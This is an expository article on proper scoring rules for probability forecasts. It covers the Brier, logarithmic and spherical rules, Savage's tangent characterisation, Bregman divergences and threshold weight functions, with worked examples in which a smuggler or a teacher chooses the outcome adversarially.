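# Proper scoring rules when an adversary may choose the outcome

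## Scoring a probability forecast, and who decides the outcome

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability she believes. Meteorologists devised the first such rules to grade weather forecasts. Economists now use them to pay people for revealing their beliefs, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews these uses and mentions two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, which grade their users with two of the best-known rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

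The phrase "on average" in that definition presupposes that the event has some probability, as rain does, and that the forecaster can weigh each report's penalty if it rains against its penalty if it doesn't. But people also forecast events controlled by someone who may want the forecast to fail, such as a smuggler who wants the customs patrol to be in the wrong place. Since the late 1990s researchers have learned a good deal about forecasting against such opponents, often using the same scoring rules that meteorologists apply to rain.

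### Expected loss and honest reports

Take an event that either happens or does not, and write the outcome y as 1 or 0. The forecaster reports a number q between 0 and 1. A scoring rule, or loss, is a function ℓ(q, y) that charges a number for each pair of forecast and outcome, and lower is better. If the event has probability p and she reports q, her expected loss is the average of the two possible charges, each weighted by its chance:

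p·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(q, 0)

The rule is *proper* if, for every p, reporting q = p minimizes this quantity. It is *strictly proper* if q = p is also the only report that does so.

The same definition covers events with more than two possible outcomes. If exactly one of m outcomes will occur, a forecast is a list q of m probabilities that add up to 1, and ℓ(q, i) is the loss when outcome i occurs. If the true list is p, the expected loss of reporting q is the sum of pᵢ·ℓ(q, i) over all outcomes i. The loss is proper if, for every p, reporting q = p minimizes this sum, and strictly proper if no other report achieves the same minimum.

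Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate the definition with a small example. You believe that an event has probability 0.6, and the rule is the yes/no Brier loss, (y − q)². If you report 0.6, your expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If you report 0.65 instead, it rises to 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425, so the honest report is better. Under the absolute loss, |y − q|, the honest report is worse, with an expected loss of 0.48 compared with 0.47 for a report of 0.65.

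Both results follow from the expected losses. The expected Brier loss of reporting q when the probability is p is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term, the *Bayes risk*, is the lowest expected loss attainable and does not depend on q. The second term, the *divergence*, is the extra expected loss from misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. In the example it is 0.05², or 0.0025. The expected absolute loss is p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q and so is minimized at one end of the scale. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 therefore minimizes her expected absolute loss by reporting 1 rather than 0.65, for an expected loss of 0.40.

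### The standard rules

Most common rules depend on one or two features of the forecast. Let r be the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and let Q be the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. The two middle columns give the expected loss of a forecaster who believes that one of two possible outcomes has probability 0.6.

| Rule | Loss | Reports 0.6 | Reports 0.65 | Status |
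|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (quadratic) | 1 − 2r + Q; for yes/no, half of that, which is (y − q)² | 0.2400 | 0.2425 | strictly proper |
| Logarithmic | −ln r | 0.6730 | 0.6784 | strictly proper |
| Spherical | 1 − r/√Q | 0.2789 | 0.2821 | strictly proper |
| Right-or-wrong (zero-one) | 0 if the likeliest outcome in the forecast occurred, 1 if another did | 0.4000 | 0.4000 | proper, not strictly |
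| Absolute (linear) | 1 − r | 0.4800 | 0.4700 | not proper |

The logarithmic loss is unbounded, so a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens receives an infinite loss. Predd and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper rule for yes/no events, only this kind of mistake can produce an infinite loss. The Brier, spherical and right-or-wrong losses are bounded. This difference seems to matter much more when an opponent picks the outcomes than when they are random.

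A proper scoring rule never gives a false report a better expected score than an honest one, and a strictly proper rule gives every false report a worse expected score. The right-or-wrong rule is proper but not strictly proper. It scores only whether the outcome the forecast ranked first occurred (splitting the credit when several tie), so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same event get the same score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 therefore expects the same score whether she reports 0.6, 0.65 or 0.95. *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes by Border, mentions the extreme case of a rule that gives the same score whatever the forecast and the outcome, which is also proper.

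The absolute loss may seem the most natural of the five to a newcomer, since it is 1 minus the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that its counterpart for continuous quantities, the linear score, is also intuitively appealing. The linear score is the density the forecaster placed on the observed value. It is improper because it encourages her to put too much probability on the values she thinks most likely.

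Terminology and sign conventions vary between papers. Predd and colleagues call a rule "proper" only if the honest report is the unique best one, and say in a footnote that some authors call such rules "strictly proper". The right-or-wrong rule is not proper in their sense, so their theorems about proper rules need not cover it. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while Waghmare and Ziegel treat them as losses and report that most recent work does the same. Switching between rewards and losses doesn't change the forecaster's best report, and neither does multiplying a rule by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome.

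### Where the idea came from

The problem arose in practice at the United States Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems encouraged "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and proposed the sum-of-squares score now called the Brier score. In his example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions, scored 0.19 on a two-category scale from 0 (best) to 2. A forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44.

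Border understandably finds it hard to follow Brier's argument that the rule rewards honesty in general. Brier precisely states only a narrower result, that among forecasters who repeat one number on every occasion, the best is the one whose number equals the fraction of occasions on which the event occurred. This result depends only on the finished list of outcomes, so it would hold whether the ten days of weather came from a random process or somebody made them up.

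The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and Border credits him with proving that it is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy, who later designed Lisp, stated without proof a description of every strictly proper rule. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the setting as one in which you pay a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that came, and must first get him to tell you what he really thinks. McCarthy also admitted that the mathematician Gleason had found an error affecting the case of two kinds of weather, and that he himself had by then lost interest. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result. In the same year Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, and the theorem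 that describes all proper rules is usually named after him. The word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, according to Gneiting and Raftery.

Brier and McCarthy both worried about a dishonest forecaster. In both cases the weather was on nobody's side.

### Four orders of play

Whether the outcome can work against the forecaster depends on who settles it, when, and what that person knows at the time.

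Weather forecasting involves no adversary. A forecaster may misjudge the probability of rain, but neither her forecast nor her methods affect whether it rains. The definition of properness describes this situation, in which the outcome is a random draw.

Now suppose a teacher writes the answer key to a true/false exam on Friday and seals it in an envelope. On Monday a student gives, for each statement, a probability that it is true. The key is no longer random. The teacher may know the student's habits and have chosen the answers to exploit them, but he cannot change the key in response to the student's forecasts. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) use this type of adversary in *U-Calibration*, a study of forecasts for users whose aims the forecaster does not know. Their adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first forecast. They choose this model for simplicity,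 and point out that it makes their negative results as strong as possible, since a forecaster who fails against an adversary who cannot react will also fail against one who can.

Suppose a customs service runs a program each evening that gives the probability that a smuggler's boat will land at a certain cove, and uses that probability to assign patrols. The smuggler has a copy of the program and all its past forecasts. If the program chooses randomly between 0.3 and 0.7 with equal chance, he knows those odds but has to decide whether to sail before he learns which number it chose. In effect, the two sides move at the same time. The random draw is the customs service's only secret. If the program always gave the same answer to the same data, the smuggler could compute tonight's forecast himself.

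In the order of play that is hardest for the service, it posts its forecast at noon and the smuggler reads it before deciding whether to sail. If the posted probability that he sails is 0.6, he stays at home and the service's Brier loss is 0.36. If it is 0.3, he sails and the loss is 0.49. He can do this using only the posted number, without a copy of the program or any knowledge of past forecasts.

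### What the average leaves out

The forecaster who believes 0.6 and reports it has an expected Brier score of 0.24, but her actual score is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If she reports 0.65 instead, the scores are 0.1225 and 0.4225. Lower scores are better, so the shaded report does better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. The honest report is better overall only after the two cases are weighted by probabilities, here 0.6 and 0.4.

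In the weather case the weights are easy to defend. With the sealed key, the student can still take them from her own beliefs, since nothing she writes on Monday changes what is in the envelope, and under those beliefs an honest report still gives her the best expected score. But the teacher may have written the key to make those beliefs wrong. The same holds when the two sides move at the same time. Given the smuggler's plan, the chance of a landing tonight is the same whichever number the program draws, so properness applies to that chance, but the customs service has no reliable way to learn it.

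A scoring rule is proper if, for a fixed outcome probability p, the forecast q = p minimizes the expected loss. This definition no longer fits when the smuggler reads the forecast before acting, because p then depends on q. If a customs officer privately expects a landing with probability 0.6 and posts that number, the smuggler keeps the boat in harbour, so the officer can no longer believe the forecast.

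Forecasters can still obtain guarantees when an adversary chooses the outcomes, mostly over long runs of forecasts and relative to a rival method. The strength of these guarantees depends on the order of play. None of them follows from the definition of properness alone, because the definition concerns only an average score, and here there is no known distribution to average over. The adversary can choose every outcome but cannot change the score the rule assigns to it, so any account of what a proper rule guarantees has to start from those scores. Properness restricts the scores more tightly than its definition suggests, and Savage's theorem gives the exact restriction.

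## Testing or building a scoring rule with Savage's theorem

Checking properness from the definition means comparing every false report with the honest one, for every belief a forecaster might hold. Savage's theorem replaces those comparisons with a condition on one curve, the Bayes risk L(p) plotted against the probability p of the event. A rule is proper exactly when L is concave and the rule's losses are the heights of the tangents to L at p = 0 and p = 1. A concave curve never bends upward, so its tangents lie on or above it. You can use the theorem to test a given rule or to build a proper rule from a concave curve.

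### Reading losses off a tangent

For a yes/no event, write L′(q) for the slope of the curve at q. The theorem then gives the two losses for a report of q:

ℓ(q, 1) = L(q) + (1 − q)·L′(q)

ℓ(q, 0) = L(q) − q·L′(q)

You can see where these come from on a graph of expected loss against the probability p. For the yes/no Brier loss, the curve is L(p) = p(1 − p), an arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1. At p = 0.6 the arch has height 0.24 and slope −0.2, so the tangent there meets the right edge at 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the left edge at 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. These heights are the Brier losses of a forecaster who reports 0.6: 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, draws the same picture for rewards, where the curve is a bowl and the tangents lie below it.

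So the forecaster chooses a tangent, and whoever settles the outcome chooses one of its two ends.

### Why the theorem holds

Under a proper rule, a fixed report q has expected loss p·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(q, 0), where p is the true probability. As a function of p, the expected loss is a straight line from ℓ(q, 0) at p = 0 to ℓ(q, 1) at p = 1. Each report has its own line, and L(p) is the height of the lowest line at p.

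Taking the lowest of a family of straight lines at each probability gives a concave curve L. At any point between two probabilities a and b, each line's height is a weighted average of its heights at a and b, which are at least L(a) and L(b). This includes the lowest line there, so L at that point is at least the same weighted average of L(a) and L(b).

If the rule is proper, no report has a lower expected loss than q when the true probability is q, so the line for q is the lowest line at that point. It touches the curve at q and lies on or above it everywhere else, so it is a tangent. The heights of its two ends are the losses ℓ(q, 0) and ℓ(q, 1), as the theorem requires.

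In the other direction, we can build a proper rule from any concave curve L by drawing a tangent at each q and using the heights of its two ends as the losses for reporting q. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects to lose the average of those heights, weighted by p and 1 − p, which is the height of the tangent above p. Because the tangent lies on or above the curve, this expected loss is at least L(p). If she reports p instead, the tangent touches the curve at p, so she expects to lose exactly L(p). No false report therefore has a lower expected loss than the honest one.

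With more than two outcomes, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. Let e_j be the forecast that puts probability 1 on outcome j, and let ∇L(q) be the gradient, the list of slopes of L in each of the forecast's entries. The loss when j occurs is the height of the plane at e_j:

ℓ(q, j) = L(q) + (e_j − q)·∇L(q)

The dot means to multiply matching entries and add the results. Both halves of the proof still hold because the expected loss of a fixed report is still linear in the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to any set of outcomes, including continuous quantities such as temperature. Their proof is a few lines long.

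Concavity of the Bayes risk also means that free information never hurts on average, as a short argument by Waghmare and Ziegel shows. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's weather follows distribution P or distribution Q. A forecaster who sees the coin can tailor her forecast to it, so her expected loss is the average of L(P) and L(Q). A forecaster who doesn't see it must issue the same forecast in both cases, so she can't do better than that average.

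### The gap between tangent and curve

On the graph, the divergence for a report of q when the truth is p is the vertical gap, above p, between the tangent drawn at q and the curve itself:

d(p, q) = L(q) + (p − q)·L′(q) − L(p)

With more than two outcomes, the gradient ∇L replaces L′. The gap is a Bregman divergence. For the two-outcome Brier score, it is (p − q)².

A divergence is like a distance, except that it usually depends on direction. Under the logarithmic rule, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.9 expects to lose an extra 0.311, but someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.6 expects to lose only an extra 0.226. Under the Brier rule, both mistakes add 0.09 to the expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with showing that for yes/no events any symmetric divergence must be a multiple of (p −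 q)², so the Brier rule is essentially the only one with a symmetric divergence.

Neyman reads the same gap in three ways. It is what a forecaster loses by lying, what she loses by sincerely holding the wrong belief, and what she gains from news that moves her belief from q to p. He also derives an identity that will matter when nobody knows the true probability. Put p = e_j, meaning that outcome j was certain all along, and the formula becomes

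ℓ(q, j) = L(e_j) + d(e_j, q)

The forecaster's loss equals the loss of a perfect forecast plus the divergence between the perfect forecast and hers. For the Brier rule the first term is zero, so her loss is the squared distance between her forecast and the outcome. The identity holds for each outcome separately, without averaging, whether the outcome is a weather event or a smuggler's choice.

A rule is strictly proper exactly when L is strictly concave, meaning that it has no straight stretches. The tangent at q then touches the curve only at q, so every false report leaves a positive gap. If L does have a straight stretch, the tangent at any point inside it runs along the whole stretch, so a forecaster whose belief lies at one end can report a number from the middle without increasing the expected loss.

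For example, the right-or-wrong rule has a Bayes risk equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which graphs as a tent with its peak at 0.5. All reports above 0.5 lie on the same straight side, so they share one tangent, with a loss of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't. At the peak the tent has a corner, and any line through it with a slope between −1 and 1 stays on or above the tent. (The slope of such a line is a *supergradient*, the substitute for a derivative where the curve has none.) The flat line gives a loss of 0.5 either way, which splits the credit for a tie. The line with slope −1 treats a report of 0.5 as a prediction that the event will happen. Both choices give proper rules with the same Bayes risk. When the Bayes risk L has a derivative everywhere, each point has only one tangent, and as Waghmare and Ziegel note, each such L belongs to exactly one proper rule.

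### Building rules by hand

The recipe is to pick a concave function, differentiate it, and substitute. For L(p) = p(1 − p) the slope is 1 − 2p, so

ℓ(q, 1) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)²

ℓ(q, 0) = q(1 − q) − q(1 − 2q) = q²

and the yes/no Brier loss appears.

For many outcomes, take L(q) = 1 − |q|², where |q|² is the sum of the squared probabilities. The gradient is −2q. The term (e_j − q)·∇L(q) comes to −2q_j + 2|q|², and adding L(q) gives

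ℓ(q, j) = 1 − 2q_j + |q|²

which is the general Brier rule. Suppose a forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The squares add up to 0.38, so she loses 0.38 if it is sunny, 0.78 if it is cloudy and 0.98 if it rains. Averaged with her own probabilities, these come to 0.62, which is 1 − 0.38, as it should be.

In general, the gradient of the Bayes risk is not enough to give a proper rule. Ovcharov (2015) points out in *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* that it fails for the quadratic function. There the gradient gives −2q_j, which is the improper linear rule up to a change of scale, and adding |q|² makes it proper. For the spherical rule, the gradient is enough up to a constant. The Bayes risk is 1 − |q|, and since |q| doubles when every entry of q doubles, the terms in |q| cancel and leave 1 − q_j/|q|. McCarthy's original description, and later Hendrickson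 and Buehler's, relied on functions that scale in this way, but Savage's form does not require it.

Two people may get different gradients for L, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so one of them is redundant. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, observe that adding the same number to every entry of the gradient doesn't change the score, since the entries of e_j − q add up to zero.

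For the logarithmic rule, start from Shannon's entropy, L(q) = −Σ qᵢ·ln qᵢ. Each entry of the gradient is −ln qᵢ − 1, and the −1s drop out for the reason just given. That leaves

ℓ(q, j) = L(q) − ln q_j + Σ qᵢ·ln qᵢ = −ln q_j

because the sum is exactly −L(q).

| Rule | Bayes risk L(q) | Loss when j occurs | Divergence d(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 − \|q\|² | 1 − 2q_j + \|q\|² | \|p − q\|² |
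| Logarithmic | −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ | −ln q_j | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) |
| Spherical | 1 − \|q\| | 1 − q_j/\|q\| | \|p\| − (p·q)/\|q\| |
| Right-or-wrong | 1 − (largest qᵢ) | 0 if j is ranked first, 1 if not (ties split) | largest pᵢ − p's probability for the outcome q ranks first |

### When a loss is infinite

The logarithmic rule needs some care at probabilities of 0 and 1. For a yes/no event, the slope of Shannon's entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. At p = 0 the curve has height 0 and a vertical tangent, so the loss for reporting 0 is infinite if the event happens. If a forecaster is certain that the event won't happen and reports 0, her expected loss includes zero times infinity, which by convention is zero.

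According to Waggoner's *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), Savage deliberately limited his theorem to rules with finite losses. This excluded the logarithmic rule, so later authors found ways to include it. Gneiting and Raftery require a rule to be *regular*, meaning it may assign an infinite loss only to an outcome that the forecast gave probability 0. An honest forecaster's expected loss is then always finite. Reid and Williamson use the same word for a slightly different condition, that q·ℓ(q, 1) must go to 0 as q does, where ℓ(q, 1) is the loss from giving outcome 1 probability q when it occurs. They require a matching condition as q approaches 1. The logarithmic rule qualifies because q·ln q goes to 0 as q does.

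You also need to define "tangent" when the slope is infinite. McCarthy remarked that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve", provided the derivative is taken in a suitably generalised sense. (He worked with rewards, so his functions were convex.) Gneiting and Raftery allowed the gradient to have infinite entries wherever the forecast is 0. Waggoner worked out the theory of such gradients in detail for finitely many outcomes, and used it to settle some questions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves open. Stated for losses, the answers are as follows.

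- Every concave L defined on all forecasts yields at least one proper rule, provided infinite losses are allowed. If only finite ones are, some curves yield none.
- If L is strictly concave, every choice of tangents gives a strictly proper rule.
- If L is not strictly concave, no clever choice of tangents will make the rule strictly proper.

Waggoner suspects that experts knew most of this already, but says he knew of no formal proofs.

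One of his examples, put in terms of losses for a yes/no event, shows how odd a regular proper rule can be. Any report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero loss. A report of exactly 0 or 1 has a loss of −1 if it is right and an infinite loss if it is wrong. Only a completely certain forecaster should report 0 or 1, so the rule is proper, though not strictly. Its Bayes risk is 0 everywhere except at the two endpoints, where it is −1. A bounded rule could not produce such a jump, because with a finite penalty an almost certain forecaster would also do better by reporting 0 or 1.

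Another problem arises if the rule only accepts forecasts within a limited range. For example, squeezing the entropy curve into the range from 0.2 to 0.8 makes it vertical at 0.2. The tangent line there goes to infinity on its left and minus infinity on its right, so a forecaster who reported 0.2 would face an infinite loss if the event happened and an infinite reward if it didn't. The average of the two is undefined. Waggoner shows which curves avoid this.

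Uniqueness is also a harder question for continuous quantities. Ovcharov notes that the entropy behind the logarithmic rule then has no standard derivative, because a small change to a probability density can make it negative somewhere, where its logarithm is undefined. He shows that this entropy still determines a single rule on a suitable set of densities.

### A concave Bayes risk is not enough

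Every loss has a concave Bayes risk, so concavity alone doesn't make a rule proper, although people sometimes remember Savage's theorem that way. The argument about the lowest of a family of lines doesn't use properness, and Bao and Takatsu state the result for losses in general. Properness adds the requirement that the report q select the tangent to the Bayes risk at q.

Absolute loss, |y − q|, fails for this reason. A report of 0.6 has a loss of 0.4 if the event happens and 0.6 if it doesn't, so its line falls from 0.6 at the left edge to 0.4 at the right. At each p, the lowest of all such lines is the smaller of p and 1 − p, the same tent as for the right-or-wrong rule. Every report's line touches the tent, but the line for 0.6 touches it only at the peak, where p = 0.5, and lies above it at p = 0.6. A forecaster who believes 0.6 does better to report 1 because the line for 1 runs along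 the right side of the tent.

A second version of the mistake, which is harder to spot, is to test a rule only by checking that an honest forecaster's expected loss is concave. Absolute loss passes this test, since its expected loss is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), but it is not proper. In a proper rule, the difference ℓ(q, 1) − ℓ(q, 0) is the slope of a tangent to the expected-loss curve at q, so it must equal the slope of the curve wherever the curve has one. For absolute loss, the difference is 1 − 2q and the slope of the curve is 2 − 4q, which are equal only at q = 0.5.

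This makes a quick test for any yes/no rule with a smooth honest-loss curve:

1. Compute f(q) = q·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − q)·ℓ(q, 0).
2. Check that f is concave.
3. Check that f′(q) = ℓ(q, 1) − ℓ(q, 0) for every q between 0 and 1.

The rule is proper on that range if it passes both checks. The endpoints need a separate check if the losses there are infinite or jump. For smooth rules, Reid and Williamson's *Composite Binary Losses* (2010) also analyzes the curvature of the arch, which it calls the rule's weight function.

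An honest forecast q has expected absolute loss 2q(1 − q). If you build a scoring rule from the tangents to this curve instead of using absolute loss itself, the loss is 2(1 − q)² when the event happens and 2q² when it doesn't, which is twice the Brier loss.

### Every decision problem contains a proper rule

In practice, the curve L often comes from how someone plans to use the forecast. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, derives a scoring rule from any decision problem using the best action for each probability.

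Suppose the customs service must decide whether to patrol a cove. A patrol costs 2 whether or not the smuggler's boat comes, and an unwatched landing costs 10. The service takes the forecast q at face value and picks the option with the lower expected cost, so it patrols if 10q is more than 2, or q is above 0.2. If the forecaster is charged whatever the service pays, a report above 0.2 costs her 2 whether or not the boat comes. A report below 0.2 costs her 10 if the boat lands and nothing if it doesn't.

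This rule is proper. If the forecaster believes p and reports p, the service takes the action with the lowest expected cost under p. Any other report leads to the same action or one that is no better under p. The argument works for any list of actions and any costs, as long as a best action exists for every forecast.

The Bayes risk here is the smaller of 10p and 2, which rises until p = 0.2 and is flat after that. If she believes 0.6 but reports 0.1, the service stays at home at an expected cost of 6 instead of 2, so the divergence is 4. If she reports 0.3, the service still patrols, and the divergence is zero. A third option, a drone that costs 1 and limits the damage from a landing to 4, adds another straight piece to the curve. The service now flies the drone for forecasts between 1/6 and 1/4, so the rule separates forecasts into three groups instead of two. As the number of options grows,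 the corners get closer together. If the best action is different for every probability, the curve has no straight pieces and the rule is strictly proper.

Dawid also shows that some changes to the costs don't affect the best actions. If the treasury adds a fixed charge for every landing, whatever the service did about it, the divergence stays the same too. If it doubles all the costs, the divergence doubles. He calls problems that differ only in these ways equivalent.

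Every proper rule arises in this way, since you can always treat the reports as the actions and keep the same losses. You can also start from an improper rule, such as absolute loss. The action is then a number a between 0 and 1, with loss |y − a|. The best action is a = 1 for any forecast above 0.5 and a = 0 for any forecast below 0.5. At 0.5 every action does equally well, so you can choose a = 0.5. If you score the forecaster on the best action for her forecast instead of on the forecast itself, absolute loss becomes the right-or-wrong rule, which is proper.

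## Testing or building a yes/no scoring rule from decision thresholds

The customs service with two options switches from one to the other when the forecast passes 0.2. Other users of the same forecast would have other thresholds. A fisherman who only has to move his nets might act at 0.05, while a navy captain who would have to recall a ship might wait for 0.9. Almost every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of the losses of such users, each with a different threshold. The weights show whose decisions count most under a given rule. They also lead to a test of properness that requires only two derivatives.

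### Threshold rules

Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast is above a threshold c. She can make two mistakes: a false alarm, where she acts and the event doesn't happen, and a miss, where she doesn't act and it does. At a probability of exactly c she doesn't mind which option she takes, so the cost of a false alarm times 1 − c must equal the cost of a miss times c. The two costs are therefore in the ratio c to 1 − c, and we can choose units in which they add up to 1. Charging the forecaster for the user's mistakes gives the *threshold rule* for c:

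ℓ_c(q, 0) = c if q > c, and 0 otherwise

ℓ_c(q, 1) = 1 − c if q ≤ c, and 0 otherwise

For the customs service, a wasted patrol costs 2, and an unwatched landing costs 8 more than a watched one. These costs are ten times the charges in the threshold rule for 0.2. The right-or-wrong rule is twice the threshold rule for 0.5, except that it splits the charge when the forecast is exactly 0.5.

Computer scientists often call these rules V-shaped. Kleinberg and colleagues define them by their Bayes risk, −|p − c|, whose graph is an upside-down V with its tip at c. Their version is twice the threshold rule plus an amount that depends only on the outcome, so it gives the forecaster the same incentives.

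### Adding up users

When the customs service also had a drone, its best option changed at 1/6 and again at 1/4. You can rebuild its losses by adding six copies of the threshold rule for 1/6 and four copies of the one for 1/4. If no boat comes, a forecast above 1/4 is a false alarm for both thresholds and loses 6 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/4 = 2, the price of a patrol. A forecast between the thresholds loses 1, the price of the drone. If a boat comes, the loss is 8 for a forecast below 1/6, 3 for one between the thresholds and 0 for one above 1/4. The service's real costs when a boat comes are 10, 5 and 2, which are 2 higher whatever the forecast.

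The numbers of copies, 6 and 4, come from the Bayes risk. Its slope is 10 up to p = 1/6, then 4, then 0 after p = 1/4, so it drops by 6 at one corner and by 4 at the other. On a smooth curve the slope falls a little at every point, and the sum becomes an integral. Let w(c) be the rate at which the slope falls at c, which is −L″(c). Then

ℓ(q, 0) = ∫ c·w(c) dc, taken from 0 to q

ℓ(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc, taken from q to 1

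The function w is the rule's *weight function*. If the forecast is q and the event doesn't happen, every user with a threshold below q has raised a false alarm, and the first integral adds up the losses from those false alarms. The second integral does the same for misses. The formulas describe *fair* rules, under which a forecaster who is certain and right loses nothing. Any other rule is a fair rule plus an amount that depends only on the outcome.

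Schervish proved the general version of this result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). His method for comparing two forecasters after a finite number of forecasts includes every proper scoring rule and every two-option decision problem as special cases. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the formula to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Savage.

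Reid and Williamson's *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) excludes from the theorem rules whose losses are infinite whatever the forecast, and rules whose losses jump to infinity at forecasts of 0 or 1. Waggoner's example, where only reports of exactly 0 or 1 counted, has such a jump. Its weights between the endpoints are all zero, so the integrals leave out the infinite penalty.

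### The derivative test

Differentiating the two integrals with respect to q gives ℓ₀′(q) = q·w(q) and ℓ₁′(q) = −(1 − q)·w(q), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses when the event does and doesn't happen. So a differentiable rule is proper exactly when, for every q between 0 and 1,

−ℓ₁′(q)/(1 − q) = ℓ₀′(q)/q ≥ 0

and the common value of the two ratios is w(q).

You can also derive the test without the integrals. A forecaster who believes p and reports q has expected loss p·ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)·ℓ₀(q). If honesty is optimal, the slope of this loss in q must be zero at q = p, which gives the equality. Substituting the two derivatives back in gives a slope of (q − p)·w(q) at any report q. If w is never negative, moving the report further from p in either direction never lowers the expected loss.

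The rule is strictly proper if w also isn't zero over any whole interval. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the slightly stronger, easily checked condition that w is positive almost everywhere.

A scoring rule that moves in steps has no derivative at a step, so the test applies to the jumps instead. If ℓ₀ jumps up at c, then ℓ₁ must jump down there, and the sizes of the two jumps must be in the ratio c to 1 − c. In the patrol example, ℓ₀ jumps up by 2 at 0.2 and ℓ₁ jumps down by 8, which is the required ratio because 2/0.2 = 8/0.8.

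The weights also determine the divergence. Reporting q when the true probability is p changes the actions only of users whose thresholds c lie between p and q. Each of these users expects to lose |p − c|, so d(p, q) is the integral of |p − c|·w(c) between p and q. With w = 2, this is (p − q)², the Brier divergence.

### Weights of the common rules

The table applies the test to the standard yes/no rules. Its last column compares the weight on a threshold of 0.01 with the weight on 0.5.

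| Rule | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | w(c) | w(0.01)/w(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0 if q > 0.5, 1 if q < 0.5 | 1 if q > 0.5, 0 if q < 0.5 | a spike of size 2 at 0.5 | 0 |
| Spherical | 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 − (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) | 0.36 |
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² | 2 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 25 |
| Boosting | √((1 − q)/q) | √(q/(1 − q)) | ½(c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 127 |

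The boosting loss comes from machine learning, where *boosting* means building a classifier by adding together many crude ones. Buja and colleagues omit the factor of ½ from its weight, which doesn't change anyone's best report.

The Brier rule gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic rule does the same when thresholds are measured in log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), because a step of dc in probability is a step of dc/(c(1 − c)) in log-odds. On the probability scale, the logarithmic rule puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and boosting loss does so even more. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting works well despite this loss.

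The weights matter when forecasts are imperfect, because two proper rules can then rank the same two forecasters differently. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which an event happens half the time. A cautious forecaster always says 0.5. A bold one always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The bold forecaster has the better Brier loss, 0.20 compared with 0.25. But a user whose threshold for acting is 0.1 does better with the cautious one. Her loss is 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss. With the cautious forecaster she always acts, so she has a false alarm half the time and an average loss of 0.05. With the bold forecaster she has a miss on 10% of occasions and a false alarm on another 10%, so her average loss is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10.

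At every threshold c, the bold forecaster's users have an average loss of 0.10. The cautious forecaster's users have an average loss of 0.5c for thresholds below 0.5 and 0.5(1 − c) for those above. The bold forecaster is therefore better for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 and worse for the rest. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, which puts her ahead overall, but the logarithmic rule gives her an infinite loss.

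That infinite loss also shows up in the weights. Under a fair rule, the losses for being certain and wrong are ℓ₁(0) and ℓ₀(1), and by the two integrals they sum to the total weight. The total is 2 for the Brier rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the logarithmic weights have no finite total. A fair rule is therefore bounded exactly when its total weight is finite, and the total limits how much an opponent who picks the outcome can make the forecaster lose on one forecast.

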